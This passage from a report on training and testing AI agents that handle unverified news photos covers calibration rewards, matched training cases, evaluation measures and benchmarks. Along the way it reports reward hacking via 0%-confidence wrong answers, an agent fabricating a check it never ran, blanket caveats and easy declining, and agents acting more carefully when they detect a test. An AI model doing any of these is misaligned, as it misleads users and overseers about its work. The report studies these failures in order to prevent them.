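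These methods need adapting for media because the best report on the Eastmere photo gives an attribution with a caveat instead of refusing to answer. Zhang and colleagues' scheme also always rewards a right answer more than declining, but "unresolved" can be the right answer about a photo. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) notes that most recent studies of this kind use tasks where a program can check whether information is missing. For photos, someone has to establish in advance whether information is missing.

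### Scoring confidence with squared error

A calibration reward requires the model to give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each claim. The penalty, called the squared-error or Brier score, is (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true and *q*² if it is false.

Suppose a claim is true 70% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
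| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For a claim that is true with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

What the agent says affects only the last part, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Bluster therefore adds 0.09 to the penalty here, and a reflexive "50%" adds 0.04.

Blanket hedging scores even worse when the evidence varies. Suppose half of an agent's claims are 95% likely to be true and the other half 45%. An agent that says "70%" every time is right on average, but its expected penalty is 0.21. An agent that states the correct probability for each claim has an expected penalty of about 0.15. The score therefore rewards caveats that distinguish strong evidence from weak, as readers need them to.

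If the score is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained models this way, accuracy fell to almost zero. Some models trained with flawed rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding 1 for a right answer and subtracting the squared error in the model's stated confidence. A model that is right with probability *p*, and reports *p* as its confidence, can expect *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is never worse than the 0 it would get for failing on purpose. If the penalty is doubled, the expected reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and one half. Tan and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in a test where some of the relevant text was missing. With the doubled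 penalty, accuracy fell by about half on the hardest questions (from 21% to 10%) but by about a sixth on the easiest (from 63% to 53%).

Damani and colleagues' version worked well when the model received its source paragraphs directly. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On unfamiliar kinds of question, ordinary reinforcement learning widened the gap, while the calibration reward roughly halved it.

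Search agents are harder to train this way. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that a small model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 88% without search to 95% after it had learned to search. They attribute this to the fact that a web search nearly always returns something, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. When they used Damani and colleagues' reward on this agent, its accuracy on one set of questions fell from 43% to 22%. A likely reason is that the expected reward for trying, *p*², is tiny for hard questions, at only 0.01 when the agent has a 10% chance of being right. Xuan and colleagues then changed the reward so that every right answer received at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, whatever the stated confidence. Accuracy rose to 46%, and the calibration gap fell from 0.53 to 0.30, which is still large.

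Calibration also doesn't show whether the agent looked hard enough. An agent that runs no checks and honestly reports 70% confidence has the same expected penalty as one that tries every check and is still 70% sure. A check that settles the matter would bring the penalty close to zero, so the agent still has some reason to look. But if looking takes many steps and often finds nothing, an agent may learn to stop early and report its uncertainty accurately. To prevent this, whoever scores the attempt needs to know what a reasonable search would have found.

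### A training set for unverified media

No published training set seems to cover the whole task, from finding a photo to wording the doubt, but the studies above suggest how to build one. It would consist of groups of matched cases that look alike at first and differ in what the checks can find. This group uses the Eastmere photo:

| Version | What the checks can find | Good report |
| --- | --- | --- |
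| Authentic and confirmable | The photographer's other pictures from that night, and a hospital notice | States that the entrance flooded, with the source and no caveat |
| Old | The same photo in a news article from three years earlier | Says the photo shows the earlier flood, or leaves it out |
| Altered | The original picture, with a dry entrance | Says someone added the water |
| Unresolved | No older copy, no photographer and no notice | Attributes the photo and names what is missing |

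The developer can start with real-world items whose origin fact-checkers later established, and save the pages that were online before the fact check was published. Otherwise the agent will just find the fact check. Every group needs both authentic and false items. Agents trained only on genuine notices became more likely to act on fraudulent ones, and an agent trained only on false items would probably learn to reject everything.

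The model should not be able to recognize the false versions by signs of editing. If the developer adds a page only to the false cases, or saves altered photos at a different quality, the model can learn to spot those differences instead of checking the source. Zhao and colleagues matched added documents to the style of the real ones, inserted them at random positions and added the same number to each type of case. Their scoring models were 13 to 20 percentage points more accurate when trained on constructed cases than on ordinary search records, which contained few examples of conflicting sources.

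Some authentic cases should also be messy. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) warns that declining becomes the easy way to earn reward when sufficient evidence is always presented cleanly. It addresses this by mixing irrelevant material into cases that still contain enough evidence. For Eastmere, that could mean putting the hospital's notice among 20 pages about other floods.

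Each case then needs a record of real checks, including the tools' actual outputs and any searches that failed or found nothing. A strong model can produce several investigations per case, and people can select those in which it made sensible choices. A few thousand may be enough to start with, as they were for EviScene. On one of Jin and colleagues' tests, the benefit levelled off after 5,000 steps, or roughly 700 investigations.

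Graders should score the report's wording separately from its verdict. They can ask whether the agent claimed more than it found in its checks, failed to specify what it hadn't verified, or warned about something it had confirmed. The developer can weight these faults by the harm they do.

### Ways the training can go wrong

If graders reward cautious language, the model may learn to add "this could not be independently verified" to everything. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to build training examples in which each expression of doubt is based on a measurement of the model's confidence. But a model can be confident about a photo for bad reasons, so for retrieved media it would be better to tie each caveat to an open question in the record of checks. It also helps to score matched cases together, such as a confirmed photo and an unresolved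 one, because a model that writes the same caveat for both will lose marks on at least one.

A model that earns reward for describing checks can earn it with less work by inventing them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that reported a "robustness check" using catalogues of 30 and 14 passages. The code it had run contained neither catalogue. An AI grader that looked only at the report gave the report full marks. Software should therefore compare every check mentioned in a report with the log of completed tool calls, and cancel the reward for the whole report if any check is missing from the log.

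The log can be misleading too. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared tool outputs that stated their limits with versions that omitted them. When the limits were missing, agents in most kinds of case claimed much more than they had found, and AI verifiers that saw the same output approved the claims. Cases about provenance were a partial exception. A reverse image search that times out should return "search failed" rather than "0 results", because an agent trained on "0 results" will learn to report that no older copy exists.

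Agents that evaluate a source's authority can end up simply preferring well-known sources. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models wrong hints on medical questions. The models followed the hints more often when the supposed source had more expertise. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), attributing a clearly false claim to a more prestigious source moved all four models tested towards accepting it.

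Models do discount some weak sources. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 adopted a false document's answer in 54% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when the document was a hedged, anonymous forum post, and in 84% when it was a trade magazine review. But the rate for an official audit report was 83%, so a document apparently only had to look professional to be this persuasive.

A training set can counter this by including cases where the council's official account reposts an old flood photo and a resident with no followers posts a real one. These cases shouldn't be so common that reputation becomes useless. The council is more reliable than a stranger about which roads are closed, and an agent that learned to ignore that would write worse briefings.

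## Testing how agents treat unverified media

A developer who has trained an agent to handle items like the Eastmere photo still needs to test whether its reports have improved. The test should ask for a briefing, as users do, and let the agent come across the photo while preparing it, because users rarely show an agent photos and ask which ones are real.

### Building the cases

A test could repeat the Eastmere user's request for a one-page briefing on what happened overnight. The request doesn't mention the photo, which is on a page the agent will probably open. Testers then look at how the briefing treats the photo. They shouldn't ask the agent to rate the photo first, because models that had to rate a notice took fewer harmful actions afterwards. If the agent never opens the page, the run provides no evidence about how it treats the photo, so testers should count these runs separately.

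As in training, each item needs matched true and false versions. The agent should see only one version per run.

The events should also be more recent than the model's training data, or the model may answer from that data. Testers can use real events from the past few weeks, but these won't work for later models that have trained on them. Invented events, like those in the Synthetic Web benchmark, avoid this problem. However, an ordinary reverse image search can't find an invented news photo, so testers have to supply their own search tool.

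Keeping some cases secret also helps. Google DeepMind (2025) splits the questions in its FACTS tests of factual accuracy into public and private sets. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, holds the private questions and runs the models on them. If a model scores much better on the public questions, it has probably seen some of them in training.

Finally, the test needs items that nobody can resolve from the available evidence. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) reports OpenAI researchers' argument that common tests and some training rewards encourage models to guess. On these items, an agent that answers "I couldn't establish when someone took this photo" must be able to earn full marks.

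An item counts as unresolved if the agent can't find enough evidence to settle it, even if the testers know the answer. For example, a tester may know that a photo is genuine because she took it. If no page or tool available to the agent can confirm that, an agent that calls the photo genuine has only made a lucky guess. To label these items, two experts could each try to resolve every item with the agent's tools and a fixed time limit. An item would count as unresolved only if both experts fail.

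### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong:

| Measure | What testers count | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False endorsement | False items that the report presents as reliable | False items the agent retrieved |
| Needless caveats | True items that carry a warning although the evidence could confirm them | Confirmable true items the agent retrieved |
| Correct attribution | Attributions that name the right source and go no further back than the agent could see | Attributions in the report |
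| Checks claimed but not run | Checks with no completed tool call in the log | Checks the report mentions |
| Caveat survival | Items whose caveat is still beside them with its meaning intact | Items in the final text that need a caveat |

An agent describing the Eastmere clip fails on attribution if it writes "the mayor said" and passes if it writes "a man whom the uploader identifies as the mayor said." For unresolved items, testers should report separately how often the agent says what is missing and how often it presents the item as reliable.

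Test results also need to include omissions. An agent that left out every photo would make no false endorsements and add no needless caveats, but it might omit the one picture that mattered to the user.

To measure caveat survival, testers can give the finished briefing to another agent, ask for a 50-word version and score that as well.

### Two agents and 200 items

Suppose a test has 100 confirmable true items and 100 false ones. Agent A adds a caveat to every item. Agent B adds a caveat to 90 of the false items and 15 of the true ones, and endorses the rest.

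| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False items endorsed | 0 | 10 |
| Caveat rate on false items | 100% | 90% |
| Caveat rate on true items | 100% | 15% |
| Difference between the caveat rates | 0 points | 75 points |

A makes no false endorsements and B makes 10, so A ranks first on that measure alone. But A's caveats don't help the reader decide which items to trust, because an item A caveats still has a 50% chance of being false. With B, the chance is 90 in 105 (86%) for items with a caveat and 10 in 95 (11%) for items without one. The difference between the caveat rates for false and true items reflects how informative the caveats are, and it ranks B first.

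The difference has a weakness too, because it treats a false endorsement and a needless caveat as equally bad. The invented costs used earlier for deciding whether to publish an item were 100 for stating a false item, 30 for attributing one with a caveat, and 5 for putting a caveat on a true one. With those costs, A's total is

100 × 30 + 100 × 5 = 3,500,

and B's is

10 × 100 + 90 × 30 + 15 × 5 = 3,775.

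So A does slightly better on this test. But half of the test's items are false, which is unlikely in ordinary use. If only 20 of the 200 were false and both agents kept the same rates, A's total would be 1,500 and B's 875. B has the lower, and therefore better, total whenever fewer than about 38% of the items are false.

The calculation also assumes that A's caveats work as well as B's. Readers will probably start to ignore a warning that appears on everything. If that raised the harm done by A's caveated false items from 30 to 33, B would do better even if half the items were false. Testers should therefore publish both error rates, so that each developer can apply their own weights to the two errors and their own estimate of how common false items are.

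A test of this size can distinguish A from B but is too small to distinguish two good agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false endorsement rates of 10% and 5%, testers would need about 430 false items for each agent, or perhaps fewer if both agents get the same items. They should also run each item several times, because an agent's responses can vary between runs. If an agent endorses a particular false photo in one run out of ten, a single run has only a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while ten runs have a 65% chance.

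### AVerImaTeC and the claims nobody can settle

AVerImaTeC comes closest of the existing benchmarks to testing whether a system reports that the evidence is insufficient. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used the benchmark's 1,297 claims. Each claim combines text with at least one picture and comes from a fact-checking article. A system has to find evidence and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. A correct verdict counts only if the system also found enough of the evidence that human annotators listed, with a threshold of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

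HUMANE won the competition with a score of 54.6% on the 352 test claims, even though it scored zero on the claims labelled "not enough evidence". The best score on those claims was 19%, from the organisers' baseline, which finished last overall with 11.4%. Only about 21 test claims have that label, so the order of the systems on them means little, but no system did well on them.

One reason is that most of the claims are false. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), whose system came third, report in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* that refuted claims make up 95% of the training set and 78% of the test set, and call the main score problematic for judging systems in real use. A system that rejected everything would choose the right verdict for 78% of the test claims, though it would still need the evidence to earn the points. Agent A uses this strategy, and a test with matched versions would detect it.

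Larger tests are affordable. Ullrich and Drchal's system made one GPT-5.1 request per claim, which cost 1.3 US cents on average, and each reverse image search added about 0.3 cents. Fetching web pages can cost more, but free software can also do it. The main expense is paying people to build and label the cases.

### WorldFact-Bench and a coin toss

*WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs real images with copies in which one fact has been changed, such as a film poster that credits an actor who wasn't in the film. It has 1,274 pairs, 1,000 of them for testing. The model gets one image at a time, without a caption or any hint about what to check, and classifies it as real or fake. The main score is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model classifies both images correctly.

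Scoring models on pairs of images exposes those that always give the same answer. The detector FakeVLM called every image real and UniGenDet called every image fake, so each was right about half of the images but scored 0% on pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best pair score, 32.2%. It accepted 95% of the real images but caught only 36% of the altered ones.

Tossing a coin for each image would get both right in 25% of pairs, and only two of the 19 set-ups tested did better than that. The other 17 were not necessarily worse than chance at recognising real images, because many of them called nearly everything real, which lowers pair accuracy even if their few rejections are correct.

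A fairer measure is the difference used for Agents A and B, which is the share of altered images that the model rejects minus the share of real images that it rejects. Flipping a coin would score zero on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 31 points, and Kimi-K2.6 with search scores 26. The researchers' own agent, PERSIST-Agent, scores about 11 with its best model, even though its pair accuracy of 18.5% is lower than coin flips would achieve.

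PERSIST-Agent keeps a table of the facts it is checking, with what it saw in the image, what it found elsewhere and what is still unresolved. When Chen and colleagues removed the table, pair accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.9%. This result gives some support for having agents keep a written record of their checks, although both scores are low.

For a news agent, the biggest gap in WorldFact-Bench is that an image can agree with every known fact and still show a different flood from the one being reported. Like the EviLens collection, WorldFact-Bench is also limited by having no "unresolved" answer.

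### MAVIS and pictures as sources

An agent may also cite a picture as its source for a sentence. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) tested this with 1,000 Reddit questions that included a picture. Models wrote long answers and cited the texts and images they had retrieved. A judge model then scored how well the cited sources supported each sentence.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best scores for support, with 79% when it could retrieve only text and 53% when it could retrieve only images. GPT-4o got 73% and 37%. Both models date from 2024, so current models would probably score higher. They may still score lower with images than with text, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer models.

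The models also used images less when text was present. When GPT-4o had five images and no text, it used 58% of the images in its answer. Adding a single text document cut that to 26%. Song and colleagues then had the models extract the facts from each document separately, without seeing the question. Across the four models, the average support score for citations of images rose from 27% to 56%. The improvement resembles what happened when GPT-5.1 described a picture before reading the text that came with it.

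MAVIS measures whether a picture supports the sentence that cites it, not whether the picture is authentic. An agent could therefore get full marks for writing "water reached the hospital entrance" and citing a fake photo of it.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out a plan to ask leading models the same questions every day and publish the results in full. The charity's fact-checkers score the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a model communicates uncertainty, acknowledges its limits and cites good sources, so of all the criteria in these benchmarks, it comes closest to scoring caveats in ordinary answers.

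In the first report, from October 2026, none of the models repeated the main falsehoods connected with the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented old information as current, and several left out caveats that an accurate answer needed. For example, they gave a rule that applied in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year. The first 22 questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, so the benchmark is useful for studying missing caveats but not photos or recordings.

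### What none of them measures

This table compares the four benchmarks with the five measures:

| Measure | AVerImaTeC | WorldFact-Bench | MAVIS | Full Fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False endorsement | In part | In part | No | In part |
| Needless caveats | In part | In part | No | No |
| Correct attribution | No | No | In part | In part |
| Checks claimed but not run | No | No | No | No |
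| Caveat survival | No | No | No | No |

"In part" overstates the coverage in several places. AVerImaTeC and WorldFact-Bench measure how often a system gives the wrong verdict when it has to give one. An agent could do well on both and still paste a doubtful photo into a briefing without comment, because nobody asked it for a verdict. SearchGEO counts false endorsements in ordinary answers, but only endorsements of products.

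The two empty rows should be among the easier to fill. A program can compare the checks listed in a report with the agent's log and confirm that an agreed caveat still appears in the final text. The main work is building the test cases and saving complete logs.

### Judges that prefer confident answers

Thousands of reports are too many for people to read, so testers often use a model as the judge. How closely its scores match people's varies a lot. In MAVIS, the correlation between GPT-4.1's scores and people's was between 0.73 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. In AVerImaTeC, the correlation was only 0.31 for how fully a system's evidence covered the reference evidence, compared with 0.50 between two people.

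The correlation was close to zero (0.06) for evidence from HUMANE, the winning team. HUMANE had submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence included pictures. People often thought the text was enough, but the judge apparently didn't. Cao and colleagues still found that human ratings mostly agreed with the final ranking, so the judge was better at comparing whole systems than single answers.

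A judge that favours a confident tone would be a bigger problem in a test of unverified media, where the best answer is often to admit that something is unknown. Testers can check for this bias by writing two versions of a report with identical findings and caveats, one in a confident style and one in a hesitant style. If the confident version scores higher, the judge is scoring style. Testers should also check for the opposite bias by seeing whether adding a pointless warning to a confirmed item raises the score.

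Narrow questions leave less room for either bias. "Does the briefing say that the date of the photo is unknown?" is better than "Is the briefing suitably cautious?"

Outsiders need access to the judge to run such checks. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 chatbot responses as "expert-judged", but the company uses proprietary technology to assess how its experts would have evaluated them. The judge may be good, but readers mostly have to trust the company on that.

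### Which product the test covers

A score applies to a particular model with particular tools and instructions, so it may not apply to a consumer app that uses the same model. Google and OpenAI made this their main objection to Full Fact's earlier trial, which used developer access. Full Fact explained that it can't tell which version of a chatbot people are using in an app. Even through developer access, it used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying a version. If a company changed the version behind the name during the trial, the results would mix two models.

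Products that look similar can perform very differently, as NPR found with chatbots and AI search summaries. A developer should test the finished agent, including its search tool and instructions, and record the exact model version and the date. A consumer group should test the app that people use, even though it can't reliably measure how often the agent reports checks it never made without seeing the logs.

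### A web that changes during the test

On the live web, two agents tested a week apart may see different pages, because someone may have published a fact check or deleted the original post in between. Saving the pages in advance makes the test repeatable, but saved collections have gaps. The AVerImaTeC organisers used text searches to collect about 786,000 web addresses for the test claims and got text from only 64% of them. HUMANE fetched the pages again with better software and got 24% more text evidence about the written part of the claims.

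Reverse image search results are hard to reproduce. Ullrich and Drchal found that Google Lens often returned nothing for older claims, such as those from 2022, or for pictures with graphic content. An agent tested on those claims could look careless because the search tool failed.

A saved collection can also make the task too easy. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes research in which leading models checked facts poorly even with web search, and giving them carefully selected evidence was the key to better results. If testers save only the relevant pages, they have already done much of the agent's work. It would be better to save many irrelevant pages too, and to run a smaller set of cases on the live web. An agent that does well on the saved pages but badly on the live web probably has trouble searching,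 while one that does badly on both may be misjudging what it finds.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave more carefully if it recognises that it is in a test. In a test of unverified media, the clues might include a town that doesn't exist, the same layout on every page, or exactly one suspicious photo in every briefing. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by including plenty of tasks with nothing suspicious and by copying the untidiness of real requests, such as typing errors and unrelated questions.

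Testers can also measure how much recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour by running the same cases twice, once unchanged and once with a line saying that this is a test of how the agent handles sources. If the line makes no difference, either the agent behaves the same when it knows it is being tested, or it had already guessed. To tell which, testers need a sample of real briefings, used with the users' permission and checked by people. If the agent drops necessary caveats in 5% of test briefings and 20% of comparable real ones, the 20% is the better guide to what users get, whether the agent recognised the test or the test was too easy.
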